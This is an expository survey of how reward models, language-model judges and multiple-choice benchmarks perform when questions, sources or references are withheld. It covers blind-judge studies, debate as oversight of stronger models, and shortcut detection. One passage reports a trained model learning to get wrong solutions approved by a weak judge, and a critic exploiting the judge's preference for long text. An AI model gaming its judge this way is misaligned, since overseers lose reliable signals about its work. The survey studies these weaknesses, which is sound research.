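With the strong generator, selection raised accuracy by 2.1 points when the reward model was given the question and by 1.7 points when it was not, so the blind scorer kept about 80 percent of the gain. That is a share of a very small gain, because the generator already solved 95.7 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without selection. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the blind scorer did better than the full-input one by three problems. The share kept also varied with the number of solutions, from half of the gain with four solutions to nearly 90 percent with eight.

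The weak generator gives a better test because selection helped it much more. The blind scorer kept 7.4 of the 10.4 points gained from selection, or 71 percent. On GSM8K alone, accuracy rose from 54.0 to 74.7 percent with the question and to 68.6 percent without it. That six-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance on a test of about 1,300 problems. Hiding the question hurt this reward model's selections as much as hiding half of the solution did.

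### Consistency or correctness?

The researchers conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it correctly solves the problem. The results support a weaker conclusion, partly because a solution often repeats enough of the question that anyone could reconstruct it. For example, if the question is how many pencils Tom has left if he has 3 boxes of 12 and gives away 5, a typical solution is "3 boxes of 12 pencils make 36. Tom gives away 5, so 36 − 5 = 31 are left."

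A reader could also spot the error in "36 − 5 = 29" without seeing the question. The question is needed only when the solver has misread it, for example by assuming that Tom has 4 boxes. If most wrong solutions contain errors in the working, even a perfect grader would lose little accuracy when the question is hidden. The share of accuracy a reward model keeps therefore depends on the kinds of mistakes the generator makes as well as on the reward model itself.

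The results with changed numbers are evidence that the reward model uses the question when it is present. If the question now gives Tom 3 boxes of 17, the old solution is wrong and its score should change, so a competent grader would produce a large absolute error. A model that only checks whether the same numbers occur in both texts would too, so the result shows that the reward model uses the question but not that it understands it.

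Swapping the questions leads to the same conclusion. Almost every solution is wrong when paired with another problem's question, so a perfect grader would have no reason to prefer any of them, and its picks would be about as accurate as unselected solutions. This happened with the weak generator, where accuracy fell from 35.2 and 33.0 percent to 24.0 and 23.2 percent. A reward model that ignored the question would have made the same picks as before, and accuracy would not have changed. With the strong generator, selection under swapped questions still gained 1.0 of the original 2.1 points. This may be because the reward model partly scores solutions independently of the question, or the small difference may be noise.

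### When the altered input is unfamiliar

All six alterations are input ablations, so the three points of accuracy that the first weak-generator scorer lost without the question could be due to missing information or to the unfamiliar format. The unfamiliar format is unlikely to have raised accuracy, so the remaining 71 percent probably underestimates the accuracy possible from the solutions alone.

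Hooker and colleagues, who used damaged photographs to show how large this effect can be, call their remedy "remove and retrain". They built it to test methods that rank a picture's pixels by importance to a classifier. They replace the top-ranked pixels with an average colour in every training and test picture, train new networks from scratch, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random pixels. If the ranking is good, accuracy falls faster than with random removal.

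They checked the remedy on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. The original model's accuracy soon fell, although only useless features had been removed. The retrained models' accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

For a reward model, the equivalent is a probe retrained on solutions without questions. This would remove the problem of format, but the probe's score would be evidence about the solutions, not the original grader. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that if the same information occurs in two places, deleting one copy changes nothing. A solution that restates the question contains such a second copy, and retraining cannot show whether the original grader took the information from the question or from the restatement.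 *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the method's scores, but this concerns the ranking of pixels and probably matters little when researchers delete a whole question.

### Splitting a reward into two parts

Swapping the question keeps the input in its usual format. Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model for general conversation, by replacing each prompt in two of its training datasets with others drawn at random. They measured the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and found that the gaps stayed centred on their original values.

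This result looks worse than the mathematics one, but part of it may be reasonable. If one response gives Paris as the capital of France and the other gives Lyon, the first is still better when the prompt is about cooking. The reward model is wrong only if its ranking stays the same under a prompt that should reverse it.

To separate the two cases, Mao and colleagues divide the reward for prompt x and response y into a sum:

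r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

Here r₂ is the prompt-free reward, which depends only on the response, and r₁ is the prompt-related reward, which depends on both the prompt and the response. Mao and colleagues also describe r₂ as showing which response the model would score higher without the prompt, and r₁ as showing what the prompt adds.

They estimate the parts for pairs of responses, because the usual training method fixes only differences between scores. Let Δr(x) be the score of the first response minus that of the second under prompt x. The model's probability of preferring the first is σ(Δr(x)), where σ is the function used earlier for the product of experts. The prompt-free gap is the number c for which

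E_x[σ(Δr(x) − c)] = ½

with the average taken over prompts that could have led to these two responses. After subtracting c, the model favours neither response on average, and what remains under each prompt is the prompt-related gap. Mao and colleagues derive this rule by requiring that the prompt-related preference carry no information about the prompt-free one, while being as varied as possible. Raising c always lowers the left-hand side, so a computer can find c by repeatedly halving the interval in which it must lie.

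Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the gap is 3 under one and −1 under the other. Then c = 1, and the prompt-related gaps are 2 and −2. With more prompts, c is no longer a plain average. For three equally likely prompts with gaps of 10, 0 and 0, the average is 3.3 but c is 1.1. This is deliberate because scores under different prompts have no common scale, and one extreme value should not decide the overall preference.

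The method's weak point is that the size of the prompt-free part depends partly on how the researchers choose to weight the prompts. When the language model that wrote the responses is available, Mao and colleagues can calculate how likely it was to write them under each prompt. For other datasets, they give the true prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among randomly chosen prompts. In the two-prompt example, raising the first prompt's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 moves c from 1 to 2.8, though the reward model has not changed. At p = 1, the whole gap counts as prompt-free.

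The prompt-free gap between the preferred and rejected responses can still be useful for choosing training examples. During training, Mao and colleagues calculate this gap for each pair, split the pairs into low-gap and high-gap groups, and train on the low-gap group. They return the high-gap pairs to the pool for later, a limited number of times. Training on those pairs does little to improve the model's use of the prompt, because its prompt-free scores already favor the correct response. The method resembles the product-of-experts correction but needs no separate weak model.

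The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench. The first two rows use altered versions of the Reddit dataset SHP, and the other two use 300,000 pairs from RLHFlow.

| Training data | Reward model built on | Ordinary training (%) | Selected pairs first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, longer response preferred in 80% of pairs | Llama-3.2-1B | 50.6 | 55.8 |
| SHP with added reversed pairs | Llama-3.2-1B | 46.4 | 51.6 |
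| RLHFlow | Llama-3-8B | 72 | 82 |
| RLHFlow | Mistral-7B | 66 | 75 |

On RLHFlow, the method also beat RRM, an earlier technique that adds artificial prompt-response pairs and scored 77 and 70 percent. When reward models trained on SHP picked the best of 32 responses, the chosen responses had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval-2 of 44.7 percent with the method and 35.8 percent with ordinary training.

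These improvements are sizeable, but they do not establish that the models make more use of the prompt. For the second row, Mao and colleagues copied some SHP pairs, swapped the labels, and added an instruction to each copy's prompt that justified the swap, such as a request for the shortest possible response when people had originally preferred the longer one. Training on the original pairs alone scored 52.0 percent, so their method recovered almost all of the score lost by adding the reversed pairs. By their own account, though, it did so by giving priority to the original pairs, and the model may simply have learned less from the reversed ones. A direct test would add the instruction and check whether the model reverses its preference.

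### Tests that a response-only scorer must fail

Testing whether a reward model uses the prompt requires two responses, each right under one prompt and wrong under the other. A model that ignores the prompt picks the same response under both prompts, so it is correct half the time, however well it judges general quality.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, ran an early version of this test using pairs of similar questions. In one pair, the first question asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Reward models built on LLaMA-7B picked the response that matched the question 53.6 percent of the time, averaged over four tasks, compared with 82.8 percent for people. In the reverse test, which fixed the response and varied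 the question, the models scored 49.4 percent. This result is weaker evidence because their training had not required scores to be comparable between questions.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) kept the prompt the same and varied a stated criterion. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the better essay depends on whether the criterion calls for nutritional and historical facts or for the economic impact. Eight existing scorers got 49 to 52 percent right without the criterion, as the design intends, and 68 to 93 percent with it. On Preference Bench, an older dataset that also supplies criteria, the same scorers got 80 to 95 percent right without seeing them. Adding the criteria changed no score by more than 2.2 points, so a high score on that dataset is not evidence that a model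 uses them.

The scorers were much worse at following an instruction that contradicted what they usually reward. Pitis and colleagues told them to give poor responses higher ratings, which should push agreement with the original labels well below 50 percent. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the reward model UltraRM's agreement fell only from 77.1 to 71.9 percent, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 72.0 to 39.3 percent. Scorers may have done better on the other test because they could match "nutritional" or "economic" with words in an essay, whereas a request for bad responses gives them no words to match.

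*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is the largest recent test of this kind. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, each paired with a prompt that suits it. Each prompt comes in three wordings. The prompts about armed robbery include a request for a precise definition for legal documents and a request for an explanation that will hold the attention of teenagers at a safety workshop.

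The design reduces a response-only scorer to chance. Such a scorer ranks the four responses the same way for every prompt. Each response is the right one for one prompt and is compared with the other three, which makes 12 comparisons. The top-ranked response wins three of its comparisons, the second wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none, for a total of 6 of 12, or 50 percent. The scorer also picks the same response as the best of four every time, so it is right for one prompt in four. Ties count as failures, so a scorer that often gives equal scores can fall below chance. Llama-3.1-8B, which rated each response from 1 to 10, got 30.0 percent of the pairs and 9.6 percent of the best-of-four choices right.

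| Scorer | Pairs correct (%) | Best of four correct (%) | Same ranking for all three wordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any response-only scorer without ties | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of answering "yes" to whether a response is good | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
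| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each response separately | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

The best reward model clearly uses the prompt. For any two responses, the benchmark includes one prompt that favours the first and another that favours the second. A model gets both comparisons right if it reverses its preference correctly, and only one right if it keeps the same favourite. To reach 70 percent, the best model must reverse correctly for at least 40 percent of the response pairs, so it keeps the same favourite for at most 60 percent. Another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 50.0 percent on pairs and 25.2 percent on best of four, as expected from a model that ignores the prompt or ranks at random.

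The ranking stability in the last column is informative only alongside accuracy. Zhou and Li treat a stable ranking as a good sign, but a scorer that never reads the prompt has a perfectly stable one. It is also unclear how far 70 percent is from the best attainable score, because language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and there is no human accuracy for comparison.

Even if response-only scorers perform at chance, a reward model could still use shortcuts that depend on both the prompt and the response, just as hiding the premise could not reveal shortcuts based on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. A formal prompt may share vocabulary with a formal response, and a bag-of-words probe that sees both could measure how much this helps. RMGAP also varies style and not correctness, so it doesn't test whether a reward model detects that a well-written answer addresses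 the wrong question.

*Poolwise* (2026) sets out a protocol that covers more of these possibilities by varying how close the substitute prompt is to the original. The substitutes include random prompts, random prompts of similar length, the prompts closest in wording or meaning, and related prompts with a different request. A reward model can reject a response under a random prompt from the mismatch in topic alone, but under a related prompt it has to use more of the request's content. Rewordings of the original prompt serve as a control, since they should leave the score nearly unchanged.

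## Can a judge model reach sound verdicts without the material it should check against?

Whoever writes a judge's prompt decides what the judge can check. The prompt may contain the user's request, the answer under review, the source the answer should agree with (such as an article or search results), a grading rubric, and a reference answer known to be correct. General-purpose judges usually receive the request and the answer, but only sometimes the rest.

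Researchers test what a piece of reference material contributes to a judge model's verdicts by withholding it and giving the same model everything else. This "blind" judge serves as a handicapped baseline for the "informed" judge, which also sees the material that the answer had to respect. The test is an input ablation, and the unfamiliar format that results probably matters less here than for a trained reward model, because a general language model can follow instructions about whatever it receives. Researchers still need to compare the verdicts with an outside standard, such as human labels or a program that checks the answers.

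### Errors that only the source reveals

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), by three employees of the company Hosho, compared blind and informed judges on seven public datasets. One example comes from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from retrieved passages, with errors marked by people. The question was how much people typically pay to build a second storey onto their home, and the system replied that the passages did not give a figure. A judge that received only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. A true admission of ignorance and a false one can have the same wording, so a judge could not have found the error from the reply alone, however skilled it was at reading.

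They measured this effect on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, where people had labelled whether a document supports each claim. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported ones it accepts. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Without the document, then, they kept only 22 to 32 percent of their gain over guessing.

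A better judge did not make up for the missing document. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the three blind scores differed by at most 0.022. Kumar and colleagues caution that this result covers only a narrow range of models. A judge that already knew the facts in a document could do well without seeing it.

A judge model that can't see the source article can flag many correct sentences as errors. On news summaries from a dataset called FRANK, a judge without the article flagged 93 percent of the faulty sentences and 80 percent of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84 percent of the faulty sentences and 31 percent of the correct ones, so the main effect of providing the article was to reduce false positives.

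Checking an answer for internal contradictions did not help either. When Kumar and colleagues added this check to a judge that could not see the sources in RAGTruth, the judge found 30 percent of the marked errors, down from 65 percent, though it also made fewer false accusations. The faulty answers contradicted their sources without contradicting themselves, whereas a mistake in a mathematics solution is often visible in the working.

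The judge found almost as many errors with a small part of the source as with all of it. In a test on 166 RAGTruth answers, it found 90.8 percent of the marked errors when given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11 percent of the text, and 92.7 percent when given the full source. However, giving it another item's source of similar length raised false accusations from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while the correct source lowered them to 7.5.

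### When more input makes a judge worse

Like other models, a judge sometimes does better with less input. On question-answering items from HaluEval, a dataset of correct and false answers, a blind judge, which lacked the relevant facts, had a balanced accuracy of 0.645 when given the question and the answer. With the answer alone it scored 0.790, close to the 0.852 of a judge that also had the facts. Adding the question made the blind judge flag 54 percent of the correct answers, up from 20 percent.

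Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question prompted the judge to form its own answer, which it then used as a reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports a similar effect in judges that answer a question before grading. These judges graded less accurately when their own answer was wrong, because they could penalise correct answers that differed from it. Kumar and colleagues' explanation is tentative because the prompts of the two blind judges on HaluEval also differed in wording.

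The score of 0.790 is suspicious because a judge with neither the question nor the facts can't check whether an answer fits either of them. The judge still recovered 82 percent of the informed judge's gain over guessing, so many of HaluEval's false answers must be recognisable from their text, either because they contain well-known falsehoods or because of an artifact in how they were written. A probe retrained on the answers alone could help separate these explanations.

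A correct reference answer can also mislead a judge. FRANK includes a human-written summary of each article. When the judge received this summary along with the article, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. With the summary alone, it scored 0.552, no better than judging blind. A good summary leaves out many true facts, and the judge seems to have treated sentences about those facts as unsupported. On HaluEval, where each question has one correct answer, the reference answer alone raised balanced accuracy to 0.919. This gain is partly mechanical, because a correct answer there repeats the reference.

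### What happens when a system acts on blind verdicts?

Many systems use a judge's complaints to revise their own output. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, whose prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as length, letter case or required keywords. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 requirements in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each response, the model that wrote it revised it, and a program counted how many requirements the revision met.

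The blind judge saw the response but not the instructions. As a control, the researchers told the models to revise without giving them any report. They also tested a perfect report, in which the checking program listed the requirements the response had failed to meet. The table includes the same experiment on HaluEval questions, where the blind judge saw the question but not the supporting facts, and on GSM8K school mathematics problems, where it saw the solution but not the problem.

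| | IFEval, requirements met (%) | HaluEval, answers correct (%) | GSM8K, solutions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| After a blind judge's report | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| After an instruction only to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| After an informed judge's report | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| After a perfect report | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On IFEval, the blind judge's reports were worse than no report. The models fixed about as many failures with the reports (90) as without them (98), but they broke 331 requirements they had already met, compared with 56 without the reports. For example, a judge that doesn't know the user wanted only lower-case letters may complain about missing capitals, and a model that adds them breaks the requirement. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the other 146 were side effects of edits made for other reasons. In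 a three-round test on 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85 percent to 73, then 71, then 68 percent.

Few deployed judges see none of the request, so this test is harsher than normal use. In a more realistic version, the judge saw what the user wanted but not the requirements on form, as if these were in a separate system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points, while it rose by 6 with the control. On HaluEval, the blind judge was not significantly worse than the control. On GSM8K, the control did the most damage, perhaps because a bare instruction to revise implies that a correct solution contains a mistake.

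When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge, blind reports again lowered the results on all three datasets, and informed reports raised them on all three. The harm from blind reports therefore does not depend on one judge, although informed reports helped much more with Haiku than with Gemini.

Kumar and colleagues wrote 83 predictions before the relevant experiments and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the thresholds they had set. Of the other 49, 28 fell short, 18 met the team's own conditions for failure, and 3 came out clearly in the opposite direction. Their theory treats a judge as a control device like a thermostat, and most of its quantitative predictions failed. The predictions that held included the gap between blind and informed judges and the harm on IFEval. The team stored the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when they were written.

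### When the source is not enough

A source helps only if the judge can verify the answer from it. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested this in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* with 755 questions about solar cells made from perovskites, a class of crystalline materials. Many questions, such as those on the median efficiency of one type of cell, covered a whole body of research. The researchers computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Six question-answering systems built on Qwen3-14B gave 4,530 answers, and 20.4 percent were correct.

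The table shows how well Claude Opus 5.5 judged these answers. Cohen's κ has the same formula as error consistency, but here it compares the judge's verdicts with the true ones. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Given with the question and answer | κ | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | Share judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
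| Reference answer | 0.982 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9 | 33.2 | 20.8 |
| Nothing | 0.557 | 11.1 | 30.7 | 23.0 |

The retrieved material added almost nothing. It contained at most eight passages, too few to confirm a median over hundreds of devices. For the one system of the six that queried the database directly, the material also included the queries and their results. These helped the judge find some faulty calculations, but the judge still accepted 26 percent of that system's wrong answers.

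The last column shows how an average can hide errors. With the retrieved material, the judge estimated that 20.8 percent of answers were correct, close to the true 20.4 percent. But it had rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted about as many wrong ones. Raw agreement is also misleading here. With only the question and answer, the judge's verdicts were right 84.9 percent of the time, but rejecting every answer would have been right 79.6 percent of the time.

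Weaker judges did much worse. Without a reference or retrieved material, Qwen3-14B had a κ of 0.087. It ranked the system that looked nothing up as the best of the six, although that system was the worst, with 4.2 percent of its answers correct. The judge accepted 68 percent of that system's wrong answers.

Some judges are unreliable even when they have a reference answer. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave judges the reference for a range of reasoning problems, including ones whose answers were formulas or short phrases. GPT-4o was right on 93.2 percent of ordinary items but only 72.6 percent of a harder set, made up of items chosen because other models had disagreed about them. A judge that rejected every answer in the harder set would have been right on 70.9 percent.

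### Why agreement among judges is not accuracy

When there is no computed correct answer, researchers often check judges by how well they agree with one another. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, measured how this agreement depends on the rubric and the reference answer. Three language models graded 15 essays from a mock Thai bar examination on a scale from 0 to 10, using the question, the official grading regulation and a reference answer. Three qualified examiners graded the same essays with the same materials.

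Krippendorff's alpha measured agreement among the graders. It is 1 when they all give the same marks and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Graders | Materials withheld | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | None | 0.77 |
| Three language models | Grading regulation | 0.57 |
| Three language models | Model answer | 0.47 |
| Three examiners | None | 0.36 |

The regulation and the model answer clearly helped the language models grade alike. But alpha compares graders only with each other, so these figures don't show how much accuracy the models lost without that material. Three judges that all graded by length alone would have an alpha of 1. The table also doesn't show that the models graded better than the examiners, even though the models agreed with each other more without the model answer than the examiners did with it.

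The examiners' low figure came from one of the three questions. Some candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the regulation has no rule for marking such essays. One examiner gave them 1 or 2 points, while the other two gave 6 to 8. On the other two questions, the examiners and the models had the same alpha, 0.75.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues then had 23 more models grade the essays. Of all 26 models, 22 marked the disputed essays in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently followed the strict one. High agreement here meant that the models shared one of two defensible readings. Choosing a judge by its agreement with most examiners would build that reading into the grades. The sample of 15 essays is too small for precise figures, but the disagreement clearly stems from the regulation.

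Consistency over time is also poor evidence of accuracy. When Han and colleagues repeated the grading of 300 answers without reference answers or retrieved material, 97.3 percent of the verdicts stayed the same, but even their best judge agreed with the ground truth at a κ of only 0.557. Researchers have also found that judges can give high scores to a constant reply unrelated to any prompt.

### The no-passage baseline in debate

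Some researchers deliberately withhold material from a judge to imitate a person supervising an AI system that knows more. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories, each with two possible answers. The debaters had the story and could quote from it, and a program checked whether the quotations were genuine. The judge saw only the debate. For comparison, judges also answered with neither the story nor a debate, and after a consultancy, in which one model argued for an answer assigned to it.

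| What the judge had | Language-model judge (%) | Human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

The benefit of debate is the improvement over the no-passage baseline in the first row. People scored 60 percent without the story, perhaps because some answers sounded more plausible than others. Debate raised their score by 28 points, to 88 percent. Measuring from the 50 percent expected from guessing would overstate the gain as 38 points. The baseline also shows whether a language model already knows the answers from training. Here the model scored about as well as guessing, so it apparently did not.

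To express the gain as a share, Khan and colleagues used

performance gap recovered = (protocol − no passage) / (full passage − no passage)

where each term is the judge's accuracy under that condition. This resembles the share recovered described earlier, but the handicapped score takes the place of chance. The language-model judge scored 92.5 percent when it could read the story, so debate closed about 62 percent of its gap.

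Debate partly undoes the handicap, because the debaters' quotations show the judge parts of the story. A judge that saw only the quotations was much more accurate than one that also saw the arguments, and a judge that saw only the arguments was the least accurate. Much of debate's benefit may therefore have come from finding the right passages rather than from helping the judge reason about them.

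Later studies support this explanation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with direct answers on nine tasks. When only the debaters had the article, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than with no article, but all the judges did better reading the article themselves than relying on debate. On tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped little or not at all.

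Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also let the judge see the whole task, in this case programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, compared with hearing only the proposer. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The pattern is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule.

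A no-debate baseline can also be worse than guessing. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer before and after a debate, having arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a gain of 16 points, but was still only 8 points better than guessing. Among the language models, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance.

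These experiments test debate as a way to reach a verdict, but the verdicts can also serve as rewards in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The baseline judge saw the problem and the solution but no critique. The trained model soon learned to get wrong solutions approved, and its accuracy declined. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and that figure. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text.

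## Which benchmarks can be answered without the question or the image?

A benchmark with fixed answers needs no judge, but a model can sometimes find those answers without seeing the whole item. In multiple-choice tests, researchers can check for this by showing the model only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four open models on three benchmarks. ARC contains school science questions, MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text.

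Each prompt contained 5 to 25 solved examples, also without their questions, followed by the answer options. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was significantly higher than always choosing the most common answer would give. Llama-2 70B had the largest gain, 33 points on HellaSwag, where it picked the correct ending out of four 58.5 percent of the time. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal the answer.

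### How can a model answer without the question?

Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations, starting with memorisation. They showed the models the question but made the options useless by giving four copies of the correct answer, four blanks or no options at all. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and the models beat the majority-class score only once, by a small margin. This is good evidence against memorised letters but weaker evidence against memorised wording, because a model that remembers the text of an answer could pick it out of a normal list of options but not in these prompts.

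Another explanation is that the options contain cues. A model may avoid any option with the word "not", or it may compare options and pick the only even number among three odd ones. To separate these two, the researchers showed one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. If a model accepted k options including the right one, it scored 1/k, the chance of picking the right one at random from those k. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong options and 1/4 if it accepted none. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than the accuracy with all four options visible, so comparing the options helped the models. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this test did better when they judged each ending alone.

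The last explanation is that models work out the missing question. The researchers asked each model to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as choosing directly. Replacing the invented question with a random one from the test set lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, so the invented questions helped. The researchers also read 50 of Llama-2's correct answers on ARC. The invented question had the same meaning as the original in only 18 of them, so the other 32 need a different explanation.

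### What happens when the model can see the question?

Success with the options alone doesn't show that a model ignores the question when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested this in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, using pairs of questions that have the same two options but different answers. For example, "the sun" answers one question and "the rain" answers the other. A model that uses only the options gets half of the questions right, as with the reward-model tests that pair each response with a prompt that suits it.

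The pairs came from 7,611 existing commonsense questions. Two questions could form a pair if the correct answer to each closely resembled a wrong option of the other, which ensured that both options were plausible. An algorithm then found the largest set of pairs in which no question appeared twice, which contained 820 questions.

Twelve models ranked in almost the same order on these questions as on the original ones. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.88 means that about four pairs changed order.

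Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the models did not rely on the options alone when they could see the question. The rankings support only the narrower conclusion that no model relied on the options much more than the others did. If all twelve had ignored the question equally often, they would all have lost accuracy and the ranking could have stayed the same.

### Is guessing the question a flaw?

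Later models write out their reasoning, which gives some evidence of how they choose answers. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. Without seeing the questions, all 12 beat random guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was visible, but in only 15 when it was hidden.

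The researchers sorted 180 written explanations for ARC items by strategy. The strategies included recalling a fact that made one option true on its own, ruling out false statements, noticing what several options had in common, and guessing the question. Explanations based on a shallow cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, were more often wrong. Where the strategy was to guess the question, the guess matched the original for 83 percent of correct answers and 9 percent of wrong ones on ARC, and for 77 and 13 percent on MMLU.

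A model's written explanation may not reflect how it chose its answer. The researchers checked that the explanations predicted the final answers and mentioned cues planted among the options, but they treat the explanations only as soft evidence. The models may also have seen some items in training, although none of the questions they guessed matched the original word for word.

One item shows how a shallow cue can let a model answer without the question. The question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because the other items belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

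Working out the question from the options takes knowledge of the subject, which is part of what such a benchmark should measure, so it is less of a flaw than picking the odd one out. But if the options reveal the question, the item can't test whether a model understands the question as written.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a rule. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each item from the options alone and guess the question. The rule flags the item only if the models get the answer right and their guessed question differs in meaning from the original. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the models solved 83 percent of items without the question, but the rule flagged only 6 percent. It flagged 31 percent of HellaSwag and 12 percent of MMLU. Removing the flagged items from 12 benchmarks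 did not change the ranking of ten models.

The rule can err in both directions. A model that gets the answer by luck usually guesses the question wrong, so the rule counts the lucky answer as a shortcut. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least two would be right on about 16 percent of items, so luck alone could explain MMLU's 12 percent. A model can also guess the question correctly but still choose its answer by a shallow cue, and then the rule misses the shortcut. This may have happened on TruthfulQA. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work had reached high accuracy on that benchmark without the question, just by picking the odd one out.

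### Classifiers trained on the options

Chandak and colleagues went beyond prompting and trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They trained it on the benchmark's own training set if there was one, and otherwise on half of the test set, keeping the other half for testing. The last column shows how much of the gap between the guessing score and 100 percent the trained model closed, or (accuracy − guessing) / (100 − guessing).

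| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | Options only (%) | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (images and questions hidden) | 10 | 51 | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50 | 83 | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91% |

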